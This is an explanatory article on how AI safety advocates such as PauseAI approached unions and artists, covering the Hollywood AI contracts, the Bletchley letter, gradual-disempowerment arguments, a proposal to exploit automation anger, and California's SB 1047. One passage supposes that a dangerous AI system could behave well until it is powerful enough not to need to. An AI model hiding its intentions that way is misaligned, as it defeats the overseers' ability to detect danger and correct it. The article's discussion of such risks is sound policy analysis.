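# AI safety advocates' outreach to labor unions and creative workers

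## Safety advocates, unions and artists before 2024

AI safety advocates are groups and individuals who campaign mainly against catastrophic or existential risks from advanced artificial intelligence. A catastrophic risk here is that an AI system causes or enables mass casualties or comparable damage. An existential risk is that humans go extinct or permanently lose control over their future. Trade unions and artists' associations instead complained that employers were using AI to watch and replace workers, and that technology companies were copying voices, faces and artwork without asking. In 2023 the two sides mostly campaigned separately, and many unions signed a public complaint that the British government was paying too much attention to the advocates' main concern. From 2024 on, some advocates sought these organizations as allies and sometimes won their support, most visibly when the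 actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models.

### What the advocates feared and what they asked for

Safety advocates feared AI systems more capable and more independent than the chatbots of 2023. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, an expert paper of October 2023, sets out the argument briefly. Checking AI decisions by hand is expensive, so companies, governments and armies that keep doing it may lose out to rivals that stop. AI systems could then take over roles on which society depends. Without enough caution, people may lose the ability to step in, which the researchers thought could end in mass death or even extinction. The paper presents these steps as possibilities, which is relevant to the unions' later description of the argument as "speculation".

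The best-known demand of that year came in March, in the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter to AI laboratories. The institute, whose president is the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, asked them to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. It said that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly, but that other AI research could continue. The letter mentioned jobs in a rhetorical question ("Should we automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones?") and, less directly, in a call for institutions that could cope with economic disruption. By May 5 it had 27,565 signatures. The institute's selection of prominent signatories includes many professors, nonprofit directors and company founders, but no union officers. It also includes Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI,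 whose image generator had already infuriated many illustrators.

At the end of May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research and advocacy nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It did not call for any particular law. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The company signatures made the statement hard to ignore, but also gave critics reason to ask why the people building the technology were warning about it.

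Encode, then called Encode Justice, worked on present-day harms from AI before it took up catastrophic ones. Sneha Revanur of San José founded it in 2020, when she was 15, KQED reported. Its members, over 1,000 high school and college students according to the digital rights group EFF (2024), worried about algorithmic bias, misinformation and the erosion of democracy. Encode says it has testified to state legislatures and city councils in favor of limits on facial recognition.

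Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. Its first action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, its volunteers want a pause on frontier AI (the most capable and costly general-purpose models of their time) until it is provably safe and under democratic control. According to ControlAI's *About Us*, ControlAI is a nonprofit with British and American arms that drafts bills, makes videos and tries to influence policymakers. It now advocates a global ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

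A six-month delay to the largest training runs is a much smaller request than a worldwide ban, so a union that agreed with one of these groups did not necessarily agree with the others.

### Contracts and laws

A union's main tool is collective bargaining. SAG-AFTRA represents screen actors and other performers, and the Writers Guild of America (WGA) represents screenwriters. Both negotiate with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which bargains for the studios. Local affiliates of the American Federation of Teachers bargain with school employers in much the same way. If talks fail, members may be able to strike. A union contract binds the employers who signed it, for a few years, on the work it covers. It does not bind companies that train language models or video generators, because they never signed it.

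Lobbying can reach AI developers who have never hired a union member, because a law on training data or dangerous models applies to them too. To get such a law passed, a film union needs support from legislators and usually from allies as well. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, does a lot of this political work for its affiliates. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* put its size at 60 unions and 12.5 million workers. Many unions use both contracts and lobbying. The Writers Guild of America West (WGAW) enforces the AI terms of its contract and separately campaigns against what its *Know Your Rights* calls the "theft and exploitation" of writers' work by AI models.

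Artists outside film and television can often only lobby. Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, pointed out in *Music and human rights leaders to hold Monday AI Day Of Action* that Hollywood's actors and writers have unions but most working artists do not. The Concept Art Association, an advocacy body for artists who design characters and settings for films and games, cannot call a strike. On October 2, 2023, Fight for the Future and a musicians' group, United Musicians and Allied Workers, asked artists to write to Congress in support of a law denying large corporations copyright in works with significant AI-made content. Their reasoning was that studios would have a reason to keep paying people if they could not own AI-made work.

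A larger coalition, the Human Artistry Campaign, had started that March with 40 associations and soon grew to more than 70. Associations Now's *Arts Groups Launch Coalition to Address Impacts of AI* lists both the AFL-CIO and the Recording Industry Association of America as participants, so labor and business were on the same side. The campaign's central demand was that AI developers license creative work, normally for a fee, before training on it. An association of about 550 audiobook narrators joined the campaign with SAG-AFTRA's encouragement. The association's chief executive had no hard numbers on lost work, only members' impressions that they were losing it.

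Licensing is very different from anything the safety advocates were asking for. A developer could fully meet the demand for licensing by paying for every song and drawing, and then build as powerful a model as it could afford.

### Two meanings of "existential"

Both sides use the word "existential", which causes some confusion. When Zack Nestel-Patt, an organizer with United Musicians and Allied Workers, called AI "an existential threat to so many musicians" in the same announcement, he meant a threat to music as a way of earning a living, and he went on to talk about protecting "our work and our livelihood".

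The clearest example came in early 2026, when the California Federation of Labor Unions gathered union leaders in Sacramento to warn Governor Gavin Newsom that their support for a presidential campaign in 2028 depended on what he did about AI and jobs. The federation called AI "the biggest existential threat facing working Americans today". In its background paper, quoted in the CalMatters column *Union leaders warn Newsom their campaign support hinges on his AI stance*, the federation described the threat as employers using AI to monitor workers, set their wages and replace them. None of these harms involves deaths, whereas safety advocates who call AI an existential threat mean that it could kill everyone.

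The union usage is more than a figure of speech, since losing a trade is a real and sometimes permanent loss. But job loss and the risk of extinction call for different remedies. A ban on firing people by algorithm would not stop a laboratory from training a larger model, and employers could go on firing people with the software they already have even if work on larger models were paused. A union leader can fully agree with the Sacramento slogan and still think that talk of extinction wastes legislators' time.

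### What the 2023 strikes won

The Hollywood strikes of 2023 made AI a labor issue for the general public. The writers stopped work for 148 days. The CalMatters column overstates AI's role when it describes that strike as about the effects of AI on the writers' craft. AI is one of sixteen headings in the guild's summary of the contract, WGA (2023), and most of the others deal with pay, streaming residuals (payments for reuse) and the number of writers a studio must hire.

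The WGA still won substantial terms on AI. Under the contract, AI cannot count as a writer and its output cannot count as source material, so a studio cannot use an AI draft to reduce a writer's credit or the rights that come with an original script. A writer may use AI if the company agrees, but the company cannot require it. The company must also tell writers when any material it gives them came from AI. Fight for the Future said the guild had stopped studios from letting AI draft scripts and hiring people to edit them, which would have secured the copyright. On the training of AI models, the WGA only reserved the right to argue later that the contract or other law already forbids training on writers' work. The contract ran to May 1, 2026.

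The actors' strike lasted 118 days. According to the Authors Guild's *SAG-AFTRA Agreement Establishes Important Safeguards for Actors Around AI Use*, their grievance arose because studios had wanted to scan background performers, pay them for half a day and then use the scans for any purpose. The new contract runs from November 9, 2023, to June 30, 2026, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Releases Summary of Agreement, Including Details on AI Protections*. Members ratified it in December with 78 percent in favor.

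Its core is a set of rules on digital replicas, computer-generated copies of a real performer's voice or likeness. SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101* explains them to members. A producer needs the performer's informed consent. The consent clause must describe the use reasonably specifically, and the performer must sign or initial it separately. Consent normally covers one project. A producer who uses a principal actor's replica in the film for which the actor was scanned must generally pay the actor for the days the same work would have taken in person. Producers may not use replicas of background actors to avoid hiring them.

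The contract makes exceptions for routine post-production changes. For replicas that a studio builds without the performer's participation, it sets no minimum fee and makes further exceptions for satire, docudrama and other uses that the First Amendment protects.

Fran Drescher, then the union's president, called these "the most progressive AI protections ever written", though Backstage's *Breaking Down the SAG-AFTRA/AMPTP Deal Summary* also reported the view that they did not go far enough. The consent requirement is weaker than it sounds. In *A.I. Consent* (2024), a bulletin to members, SAG-AFTRA said that a producer can refuse to hire someone who declines a replica. A star can probably afford to lose a job that way, but a background actor with rent to pay has little practical choice but to accept the scan.

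The sharpest dispute within SAG-AFTRA was over "synthetic performers", figures that AI generates without copying any recognizable person. The producers agreed only to notify the union and bargain. Justine Bateman, an actor and filmmaker who had advised the union on AI during the negotiations, publicly objected to it accepting synthetic performers at all, according to Axios' *Actors get AI compensation in historic contract* (2023). The Authors Guild notes that the actors got regular meetings with the producers about pay for training data.

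Both unions, then, won rules on what a studio may do with AI. Neither contract slowed the development of any model.

### The letter to the Bletchley summit

While the actors were still on strike, the British government was preparing an international AI Safety Summit for November 1 and 2, 2023, at Bletchley Park. On October 30, more than 100 organizations and individuals published an open letter to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak that called the summit "a missed opportunity". Three groups coordinated the letter: the Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation of 48 British unions with 5.5 million members; Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI; and the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organization. The TUC published the full text, which matches the extracts in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* by Connected by Data's campaigner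 Adam Cantwell-Corn (2023).

The signatories said that the summit had "marginalised" the "communities and workers most affected by AI" and that its agenda was "overly focused on speculation about the remote ‘existential risks’ of ‘frontier’ AI systems". They added that the companies behind those systems were now trying to shape the rules. They contrasted existential risks with harms that people already felt, such as "being fired from your job by algorithm", unfair profiling for a loan, biometric surveillance, and artists "being squeezed out". Kate Bell, the TUC's assistant general secretary, said that it "shouldn't just be tech bros and politicians" who shape the future of AI.

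British union signatories included Unite, Unison, Prospect and the National Union of Journalists, and the shopworkers' union Usdaw announced its signature in *Global Summit on AI Safety* (2023). The AFL-CIO in the United States also signed, as did the European Trade Union Confederation, which has 45 million members, and the International Trade Union Confederation, which has 191 million according to Computer Weekly. These totals overlap because the large confederations count the members of the smaller ones, and a federation's signature is weak evidence of what individual members think about frontier AI. Even so, organized labor had taken a position critical of AI safety policy's priorities.

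The letter was less hostile than the scare quotes suggest, though. The signatories wrote that dealing with present problems would "lay the foundations for managing future risks", which is a claim about what to do first, not a claim that future risks were imaginary. Amnesty International (2023), another signatory, was blunter in its own comment, urging that "speculative discourses on ‘existential threats’" should not lead the summit.

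Sunak had in a way already answered in a speech on October 26, when he said that existential risk was not something people needed "to be losing sleep over right now", but that the consequences would be "incredibly serious" if it came about. Verdict reported that his representative Matt Clifford had explained the guest list by saying that the venue was small and only 100 people could come. That limit does not account for why unions got so few of the places.

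Safety advocates were campaigning around the same summit. PauseAI protested outside, while ControlAI tried to stop governments from endorsing "scaling policies", the conditions that AI companies write for themselves before building larger models. ControlAI's *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* lists among its achievements a speech in which Sunak recognized AI as a major extinction risk, though this is ControlAI's own account of its influence. ControlAI was therefore celebrating the emphasis that the other campaign was protesting against, but neither wanted the developers to write their own rules.

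### Why the advocates went looking for allies

The Bletchley letter was one of several criticisms that autumn that accused safety advocates of insularity and of drawing attention away from people who were already being hurt. Myers West and Kak, who lead the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, wrote in The Atlantic that discussions of AI were often far removed from how people actually use it, citing the extinction statement that AI executives had signed. In a joint statement with other civil society groups, the AI Now Institute warned that treating a narrow part of the industry as the main experts on AI risk would concentrate power further. Human Rights Watch (2023) joined 86 rights organizations in asking Congress to focus on AI's current impacts and to consult the communities affected.

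They usually replied that one can worry about both. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) argued this in TIME, and the expert paper of October 2023 made nearly the same point: "This is not a question of either/or." The Center for AI Safety's release on extinction had also called it crucial to address the harms already under way. Five days before the Bletchley letter, the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice jointly asked leading members of Congress for three policies meant to address present and future harms together (*AI Licensing for a Better Future*, Future of Life Institute, 2023).

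The reply's logic is fine, but it was probably not enough politically, because the critics objected to who was taking part and how much time the agenda took up. Another essay by AI researchers changes neither. An actors' or teachers' union appearing alongside the advocates would be a better answer.

The advocates were also short of people. Encode had about a thousand students, some of them too young to vote. PauseAI was six months old at the end of 2023's summit season. The pause letter had tens of thousands of signatures, but signing it did not make anyone a member of an organization, and signers might never hear from the organizers again. The Center for AI Safety could cite a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future, but a poll does not bring people to a hearing. Unions have dues-paying members in most legislative districts, and they can tell a governor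 that his next campaign depends on his answer, as California unions did in 2026. This is probably why the advocates approached unions, though that is an inference from these numbers.

Neither Hollywood contract settled whether a developer may train a model on a writer's script or an actor's performance, and the studios could not have settled it on behalf of OpenAI. The guilds had to take that question to the courts or to lawmakers, and safety advocates were already writing to the lawmakers.

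## How job loss is used to argue for catastrophic risk

Advocates who want a union's help have to connect its members' complaints about losing work to AI with catastrophic risk, which most members have probably never raised at a meeting. Advocates and researchers have done this in four main ways. Some start with job loss because it is a familiar worry that gets people to listen to a less familiar one. Some cite it as evidence of what AI companies intend. Others argue that people would lose control of their societies once firms and governments no longer needed their labor. Two philosophers have proposed using job loss to build support for a ban on AI research, arguing that anger over automation could lead to a ban when fear of extinction has not.

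A single leaflet can use job loss in all four ways, but they need very different amounts of proof. Job loss works as an entry point as long as people care about their jobs. Anyone who presents it as a mechanism for catastrophe has to explain how unemployment would leave people powerless or dead.

### Job loss as an entry point

PauseAI's campaign page *AI is not just coming for your job* argues in steps from job loss to human extinction. It first lists threatened occupations, from lawyers and radiologists to screenwriters and drivers. It then calls job loss "only the tip of the iceberg" and describes institutions handing decisions about hiring, firing, loans, diagnoses and bail to AI systems that nobody fully understands. The Bletchley letter also raised firing by algorithm and unfair treatment of loan applicants, but the unions cited them as reasons to spend less time on existential risk,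 while PauseAI uses them to lead up to it. The page then describes systems more capable than humans in every domain, including building more powerful AI, and finally cites scientists who warn that this could end in human extinction.

PauseAI argues that the threats of unemployment and extinction come from the same race between the same companies, not that unemployment leads to extinction. That is reasonable, but an AI system can take someone's job without being dangerous. A call center can replace its staff with a fairly modest model, and the pause PauseAI wants would not help those workers because it covers only the most dangerous systems. It could do a lot for workers whose jobs today's models cannot yet do, since those jobs are at risk only if the models improve.

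PauseAI says openly that its effort "is not a campaign to save any one job." Its chapters are collecting stories from workers and trying to build coalitions with unions, student groups, parents' associations, healthcare workers and the creative industries.

Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American chapter, took the same message to People's World, a left-wing, pro-labor news site. Clark Johnson's article, *Is AI's brave new world unsafe for workers and humanity?*, moves from forecasts of white-collar unemployment to bioweapons and human extinction within a few paragraphs. Elmore demands that developers be required to prove their technology safe, rather than safety advocates having to prove it deadly. The article has a good deal about workers but no demand that a union could take into contract talks.

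### The companies' stated aim as evidence of intent

PauseAI supports its claim that the laboratories want everyone's job by quoting OpenAI's 2018 charter, in which the company defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's mission in the charter is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and the words about work only define AGI, so PauseAI is not quite right to present building such systems as the mission. Omitting the aim of benefiting humanity is unfair to OpenAI, but it does not change much, because OpenAI also said in the charter that it would try to build AGI itself.

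The first of the two quotations is popular well beyond PauseAI. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays on what AI could do to ordinary people's economic and political power, cites the same definition and reports that Anthropic, Meta, DeepSeek and Google have made similar claims about their goals.

OpenAI has since softened its language. In *Our principles* (2026), Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, kept the mission but did not repeat the definition. He wrote instead of "universal prosperity" and said that governments may need to consider "new economic models" so that everyone can share the gains. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) described the new principles as more political and more concerned with the present than the charter was. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* claimed that "the human role becomes more important" as AI systems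 grow more capable, because people will set the direction and apply judgment.

None of this means OpenAI has dropped its aim of building AGI. But the charter defines AGI by what a system can do, and OpenAI's customers would decide whether to dismiss anyone. The quotation is good evidence that a leading developer set out to build something that could substitute for most workers, but weaker evidence that the company wants them out of work.

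To get from job loss to catastrophe, the argument must add that AI research is itself economically valuable work. OpenAI expects that within the next few years, AI doing AI research will determine the pace of progress. If that is right, a system that can replace programmers can also help build its successors, perhaps faster than anyone can check them. Without this step, a union learns from the charter only that technology companies hope to sell a substitute for labor.

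### Job loss as the mechanism

David Krueger, a University of Montreal professor whom People's World also interviewed, made a different argument: "labor doesn't just give you money, it gives you power". *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), which Krueger co-wrote, develops this idea at length. It describes a catastrophe that requires no AI rebellion and no dramatic advance, whereas most accounts of AI catastrophe involve a sudden seizure of control or deliberate misuse.

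The argument starts from the question of why economies and governments serve people, to the extent that they do. Part of the answer is that people deliberately influence them by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. Less obviously, firms need workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so both have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. People also mostly produce things for other people. In the United States, about 60 percent of GDP goes to pay for labor, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP.

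The argument is roughly that firms replace workers with AI because their competitors do, and because AI doesn't come with the minimum wages, safety standards and payroll contributions that human labor does. Workers and employers expect this and invest less in training, which makes people even less competitive. As wages shrink, people spend less, so businesses have less reason to make what people want. Unions lose leverage because employers can turn to AI instead.

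A state funded by taxes on AI profits also depends less on having productive citizens. Police officers and soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but an automated force might not, and AI surveillance could let a government break up protests before they start. Culture also comes to depend less on people, with human artists confined to niche markets or to directing AI systems that produce most of the work. These changes reinforce one another, since companies that grow rich from automation can spend the money lobbying against limits on it.

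Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the milder one, people live comfortably on public payments or investments but no longer influence the economy or the state. In the harsher one, they cannot afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. The researchers consider permanent loss of influence an existential catastrophe in itself, and think extinction could follow. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents a much shorter version as a flowchart, in which capable AI spreads, displaces people from viable jobs and leaves them unable to pay for basic needs.

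Drago and Laine describe a similar sequence in offices, in more detail, and call it "pyramid replacement". They expect a large white-collar company to hire fewer juniors at first and later none, because AI agents can do entry-level work and a hiring freeze causes less trouble than layoffs. The company then uses a recession or a bad quarter as an excuse to dismiss its remaining junior staff, and better systems take over the work of managers. Eventually only the top executives remain, and in a few companies the board may replace even them, though Drago and Laine call this stage their most speculative. They list union pressure among the things that could slow the process.

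Drago and Laine's larger argument is that powerful organizations have an incentive to look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten their hold on power through votes or unrest. AI that replaces labor removes the economic reason, and people without money find it harder to make demands. They compare the result to the "resource curse", the tendency of some countries with great mineral wealth to neglect their citizens because the money comes from minerals. Their example of schools should interest a teachers' union. They argue that parents may go on wanting human teachers, but a government that does not need educated workers has less reason to pay for schools.

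The evidence from oil states is mixed, as Drago and Laine acknowledge. They quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand live births, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Norway did far better than either, but it was a stable democracy with a competent civil service before it found oil. Living off resources therefore does not determine how a government treats its people. Eibl and Hertog think much depends on what rulers believe they must do to stay in power, which is encouraging for labor organizers. Drago and Laine reply that the intelligence curse would be stronger, because an oil state still needs people in its army and ministries.

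In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) argues that such scenarios make people far too passive. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe many feedback loops that make matters worse and none that counteract them. Disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organized resistance, from the Luddites who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812 to the Writers Guild strike. He also expects countries to diverge, with the European Union's stronger labor protections absorbing some of the shock. He is surely right that people will resist, but it is less clear that the resistance would work. Kulveit and colleagues think that strikes and protests get weaker as automation proceeds, so a lot depends on how early that happens.

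### An illustrative strike

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a firm's workers produce $1 million of output a day after the cost of materials, and the firm pays them $600,000 a day, which matches labor's share of the American economy. They all go on strike, so the firm stops paying wages. AI can do some of their work at a running cost of ten cents per dollar of output.

| Share of strikers' output that AI can do | Output lost per day | Wages saved per day | Cost of AI per day | Effect on the firm's daily earnings |
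|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1,000,000 | $600,000 | $0 | −$400,000 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $600,000 | $50,000 | +$50,000 |
| 95% | $50,000 | $600,000 | $95,000 | +$455,000 |

Without AI, the strike costs the firm $400,000 a day, which gives it a good reason to settle. If AI can do about 44 percent of the strikers' work, the firm breaks even, because the lost output and the cost of AI equal the wages saved. At 50 percent, the firm earns slightly more during the strike than when its workers are on the job. At 95 percent, it would have little reason to want most of the strikers back. Under these assumptions, a union loses its economic threat well before AI can do the whole job.

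The table's assumptions favor the firm, though. Customers who leave during a strike may not return. More importantly, the table treats output as divisible, which it often is not. A studio that has 95 percent of a film but no lead actor has nothing to release. If AI can do everything except one indispensable step, the firm loses all its output and the strike costs $400,000 a day, as it does without AI. The few workers who perform that step would then have a great deal of leverage, and their colleagues would depend on their solidarity.

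Unions have a reason to act early even if they aren't concerned about extinction, because their bargaining power may shrink. The Hollywood guilds won their AI terms while a strike could still hurt the studios. They have to renegotiate those terms every few years with whatever leverage they have left, whereas a law stays in force until legislators repeal it.

### Job loss as a lever for a ban

Kulveit and colleagues want to prevent mass displacement. *Automation and its Discontents* (Sterri and Skjelbred, 2025), a paper in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, considers whether safety advocates should instead use it.

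They build on work by three other philosophers, Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, who argue that humanity's survival may require a long-lasting ban on research into advanced AI. Cappelen and his co-authors worry that ordinary safety work makes such a ban less likely, because every small accident it prevents is one fewer warning to the public. They suggest letting accidents happen and using them to campaign for the ban.

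Sterri and Skjelbred accept that people will not support a ban until they can see harm from AI, but they doubt that accidents are a good way to show it. They think it is morally hard to justify letting people come to serious harm for a political goal that may never be reached and may not be necessary. Accidents are also unreliable. AI companies can call a small one a glitch and promise a fix, and after a huge one it may be too late to stop the technology. A useful accident may also never happen, because a dangerous system could behave well until it was powerful enough that it no longer needed to.

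Automation looks more promising to them. Their argument has roughly these premises:

- A lasting ban needs strong public support, both to pass it and to keep enforcing it.
- Rapid automation, or a reasonable expectation of it, will anger a very large number of people, and companies cannot dismiss mass unemployment as a glitch.
- Labor movements can turn this anger into political demands in many countries at once, which a small elite of safety advocates cannot.

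Sterri and Skjelbred conclude that safety advocates should ally with labor and use anger over job loss to push for an international ban on frontier research. They argue that workers would support freezing AI to keep their jobs, and that the freeze would "incidentally" protect everyone from extinction. They also expect support from small businesses and other employers that stand to lose from rapid automation.

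The plan depends on jobs disappearing quickly. If they disappear slowly, some workers find new ones, politicians placate the rest with small concessions, and people who lose out blame themselves for not retraining. Sterri and Skjelbred write that "workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion". They therefore suggest that advocates might, in the short run, support faster automation and oppose policies that cushion it, such as labor protections, taxes on AI deployment and a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone).

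They warn that skilled people who lose their jobs might misuse AI to commit atrocities, voters might turn to authoritarian parties, and unstable countries might be more likely to go to war. But they think slowing automation would be dangerous too, because a ban that covered only the *use* of AI would let research continue, and a sudden release of much stronger systems later could be worse than a gradual one.

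The paper is largely a thought experiment. Sterri and Skjelbred treat the AI safety community almost as a single agent that could carry out a plan, which it plainly is not. PauseAI, for example, asks for a pause now and does not suggest speeding up layoffs first.

### Would mass unemployment come in time?

Waiting for a labor backlash is risky because AI could become dangerous before it puts many people out of work. A laboratory can train a more capable model without persuading hospitals, banks and schools to reorganize around it.

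Sterri and Skjelbred reply that advanced models cost so much that investors will want to see profits along the way. Developers must therefore keep releasing products, which should automate a lot of work before any model threatens humanity. This reply is hard to reconcile with their observation, in the same paper, that businesses have been slow to adopt AI even though current models could replace people in much knowledge work. Investors have already committed enormous sums without first seeing mass unemployment, and a laboratory can use its strongest model for its own research before selling it.

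A better reply is that workers can act before the layoffs happen. Sterri and Skjelbred allow that expecting automation could be enough to make workers act, and the Hollywood unions went on strike partly over what studios might do with AI. This helps campaigns like PauseAI's, which rely on people acting before the harm occurs. It helps the case for hastening automation much less, because if expecting job losses is enough, workers don't need to lose their jobs first.

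The timing problem does not affect gradual disempowerment in the same way, because job displacement is part of how that catastrophe happens, so the catastrophe cannot come before it. A more sudden disaster could still make the discussion irrelevant.

### Would redistribution settle the matter?

If a government taxed AI profits and paid every displaced worker a good income, many workers would still miss their jobs, but the anger that this strategy depends on would probably subside. The chance that someone uses AI to make a bioweapon, or that a laboratory loses control of a system, would not change. Altman's remark about new economic models suggests that at least one developer would be willing to discuss this sort of bargain. As with licensing, a company could pay the tax and keep training larger models.

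Kulveit and colleagues think redistribution would not deal with the scenario they describe, because people who live on government payments would lose the influence they had as taxpayers, while the government would gain power over them. The problem would move from the economy to the state, which faces its own pressures to rely on AI. Drago and Laine add that many governments are already deep in debt, and that a government that taxed AI heavily to pay for a basic income might fall behind its rivals.

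The argument about political dependence is stronger, but it depends on how strong a state's institutions already are. As in Norway, a state can get much of its income from something other than its citizens' work and still answer to them, if its institutions were strong beforehand. A union could reasonably respond to the intelligence curse by demanding both good payments and firm legal protection for voting, protest and organizing, which would not require a pause.

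These scenarios also come with proposals other than a pause. Kulveit and colleagues discuss requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting what AI may own, and taxing AI revenue to subsidize human work. They expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps and admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Drago and Laine want society to protect itself against AI disasters, build tools that help workers instead of replacing them, and strengthen democratic institutions. They reject the idea that the outcome is inevitable.

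### The charge of using workers

The accusation that advocates are using workers for their own ends came up early, in a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site popular with people who worry about existential risk. *Unions for AI safety?* proposed that advocates help organize AI engineers, who could strike for slower and more careful development. One commenter asked how organizers would recruit engineers who did not believe in extinction risk, writing that "This seems hard if you want to be honest about the main goal". Another pointed out that workers often take action over their own safety but much less often over problems like carbon pollution that do not directly affect their work. Others doubted that engineers wanted a slowdown, because they might lose their jobs. The author replied that unions have a long record of promoting safety, and that having to bargain with a union would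 probably make a company more careful.

The question of honesty also applies to actors, teachers and truck drivers. Allies can have different motives. A union might campaign against a chemical plant to protect its members' lungs, while an environmental group campaigns against it to protect the river. Neither is exploiting the other as long as both know what they are supporting and both benefit. PauseAI does well on openness, since anyone who reads its page to the end can see that it is not a jobs campaign. It does less well on benefits to workers, because a pause on future models would not protect them from the models their employers already have.

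Sterri and Skjelbred's proposal does badly on both counts. They concede that it is "ethically dubious", but defend it by arguing that society normally lets firms replace workers with machines, with proper notice, because automation makes almost everyone better off in the long run. They consider it much less objectionable than exploiting accidents, which they place closer to terrorism. The comparison with firms is weak because a firm that automates does not usually claim to be on its workers' side. Advocates who opposed unemployment payments and later offered to help unions with the resulting unemployment would be doing something worse than automating.

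Sterri and Skjelbred recognize part of this problem when they discuss credibility. Advocates would struggle to organize workers against AI after doing nothing to prevent automation, so they imagine a division of labor in which some advocates speed up automation while others build the coalition. They leave open whether this could work without becoming public and defeating itself. It probably could not, since they have published the idea in a journal. A union official who read the paper would have good reason to ask any safety group where it stood on labor protections and unemployment support.

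### The future of work as a safety problem of its own

Advocates can also avoid the charge by caring about work for its own sake. In *Position: AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, a 2025 paper at a leading machine learning conference, Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty criticize safety researchers for concentrating on misuse and existential risk. They argue that the greatest immediate risk may be the damage to workers' agency and economic dignity. They cite Kulveit and colleagues on how people lose influence when AI replaces their labor, but they treat insecure careers, weaker bargaining power and a shrinking market for creative work as serious harms even without a risk of extinction.

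A union could make several of their criticisms. They object that companies automate faster than society can adapt and that the gains go mainly to those who own the technology. They also quote an AI industry leader's comment that, if some creative jobs disappear, "maybe they shouldn't have been there in the first place". Their recommendations include support for displaced workers, open training data, royalties for the people whose work goes into it, better detection of AI-generated content, and a wider range of people in policymaking so that the industry does not write its own rules.

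A union can support nearly all of this without taking a view on superintelligence. An advocate who mainly fears extinction would gain some trust by supporting it too, but would still have to argue separately for slowing frontier AI.

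## SAG-AFTRA and California's SB 1047

SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophes. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed it in September, after the Legislature had passed it and while Governor Gavin Newsom was deciding whether to sign. The union's own grievance was deepfakes, AI-made fakes of a real person's face or voice, which the bill did not regulate. Job loss, which PauseAI and others use to lead people toward concern about catastrophic risk, had little to do with the endorsement. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29.

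### What the bill required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill. The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations if the computing power for the training cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by training a covered model further, if the extra training took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

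The bill also set rules for computing clusters that can perform at least 10²⁰ operations per second. Running at full speed, a cluster at that threshold would take 10⁶ seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10²⁶ operations. Encode Justice told legislators in June that no public model had yet reached 10²⁶ operations, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). From 2027, a state agency would have revised the operation thresholds every year, while the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation.

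The bill required developers to guard against "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from an AI system that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar severity counted too. A developer was not responsible if its model had only repeated information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

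SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a covered model, to protect it against theft and misuse, make sure they could shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol explaining how they would test for critical harms. They would have had to follow the protocol and publish a redacted copy. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing a critical harm, and from punishing employees or contractors for reporting dangers. Developers would also have needed a yearly outside audit from 2026, and would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general.

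The attorney general could sue developers that broke these rules. If a violation hurt someone, damaged property or put the public in imminent danger, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for a later violation. For a model just above the $100 million threshold, that is about $10 million and then $30 million, plus damages.

The bill contained no rule on jobs, likeness or copyright. The word "deepfakes" appears only in the official summary at the front, in a description of an existing California law. If someone had used AI to make a fake nude picture of an actor, SB 1047 would not have applied unless the program ran on one of the very large models, and even then the picture would have fallen far short of a critical harm. A developer could also have trained a covered model on films without asking or paying anyone and still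 have complied.

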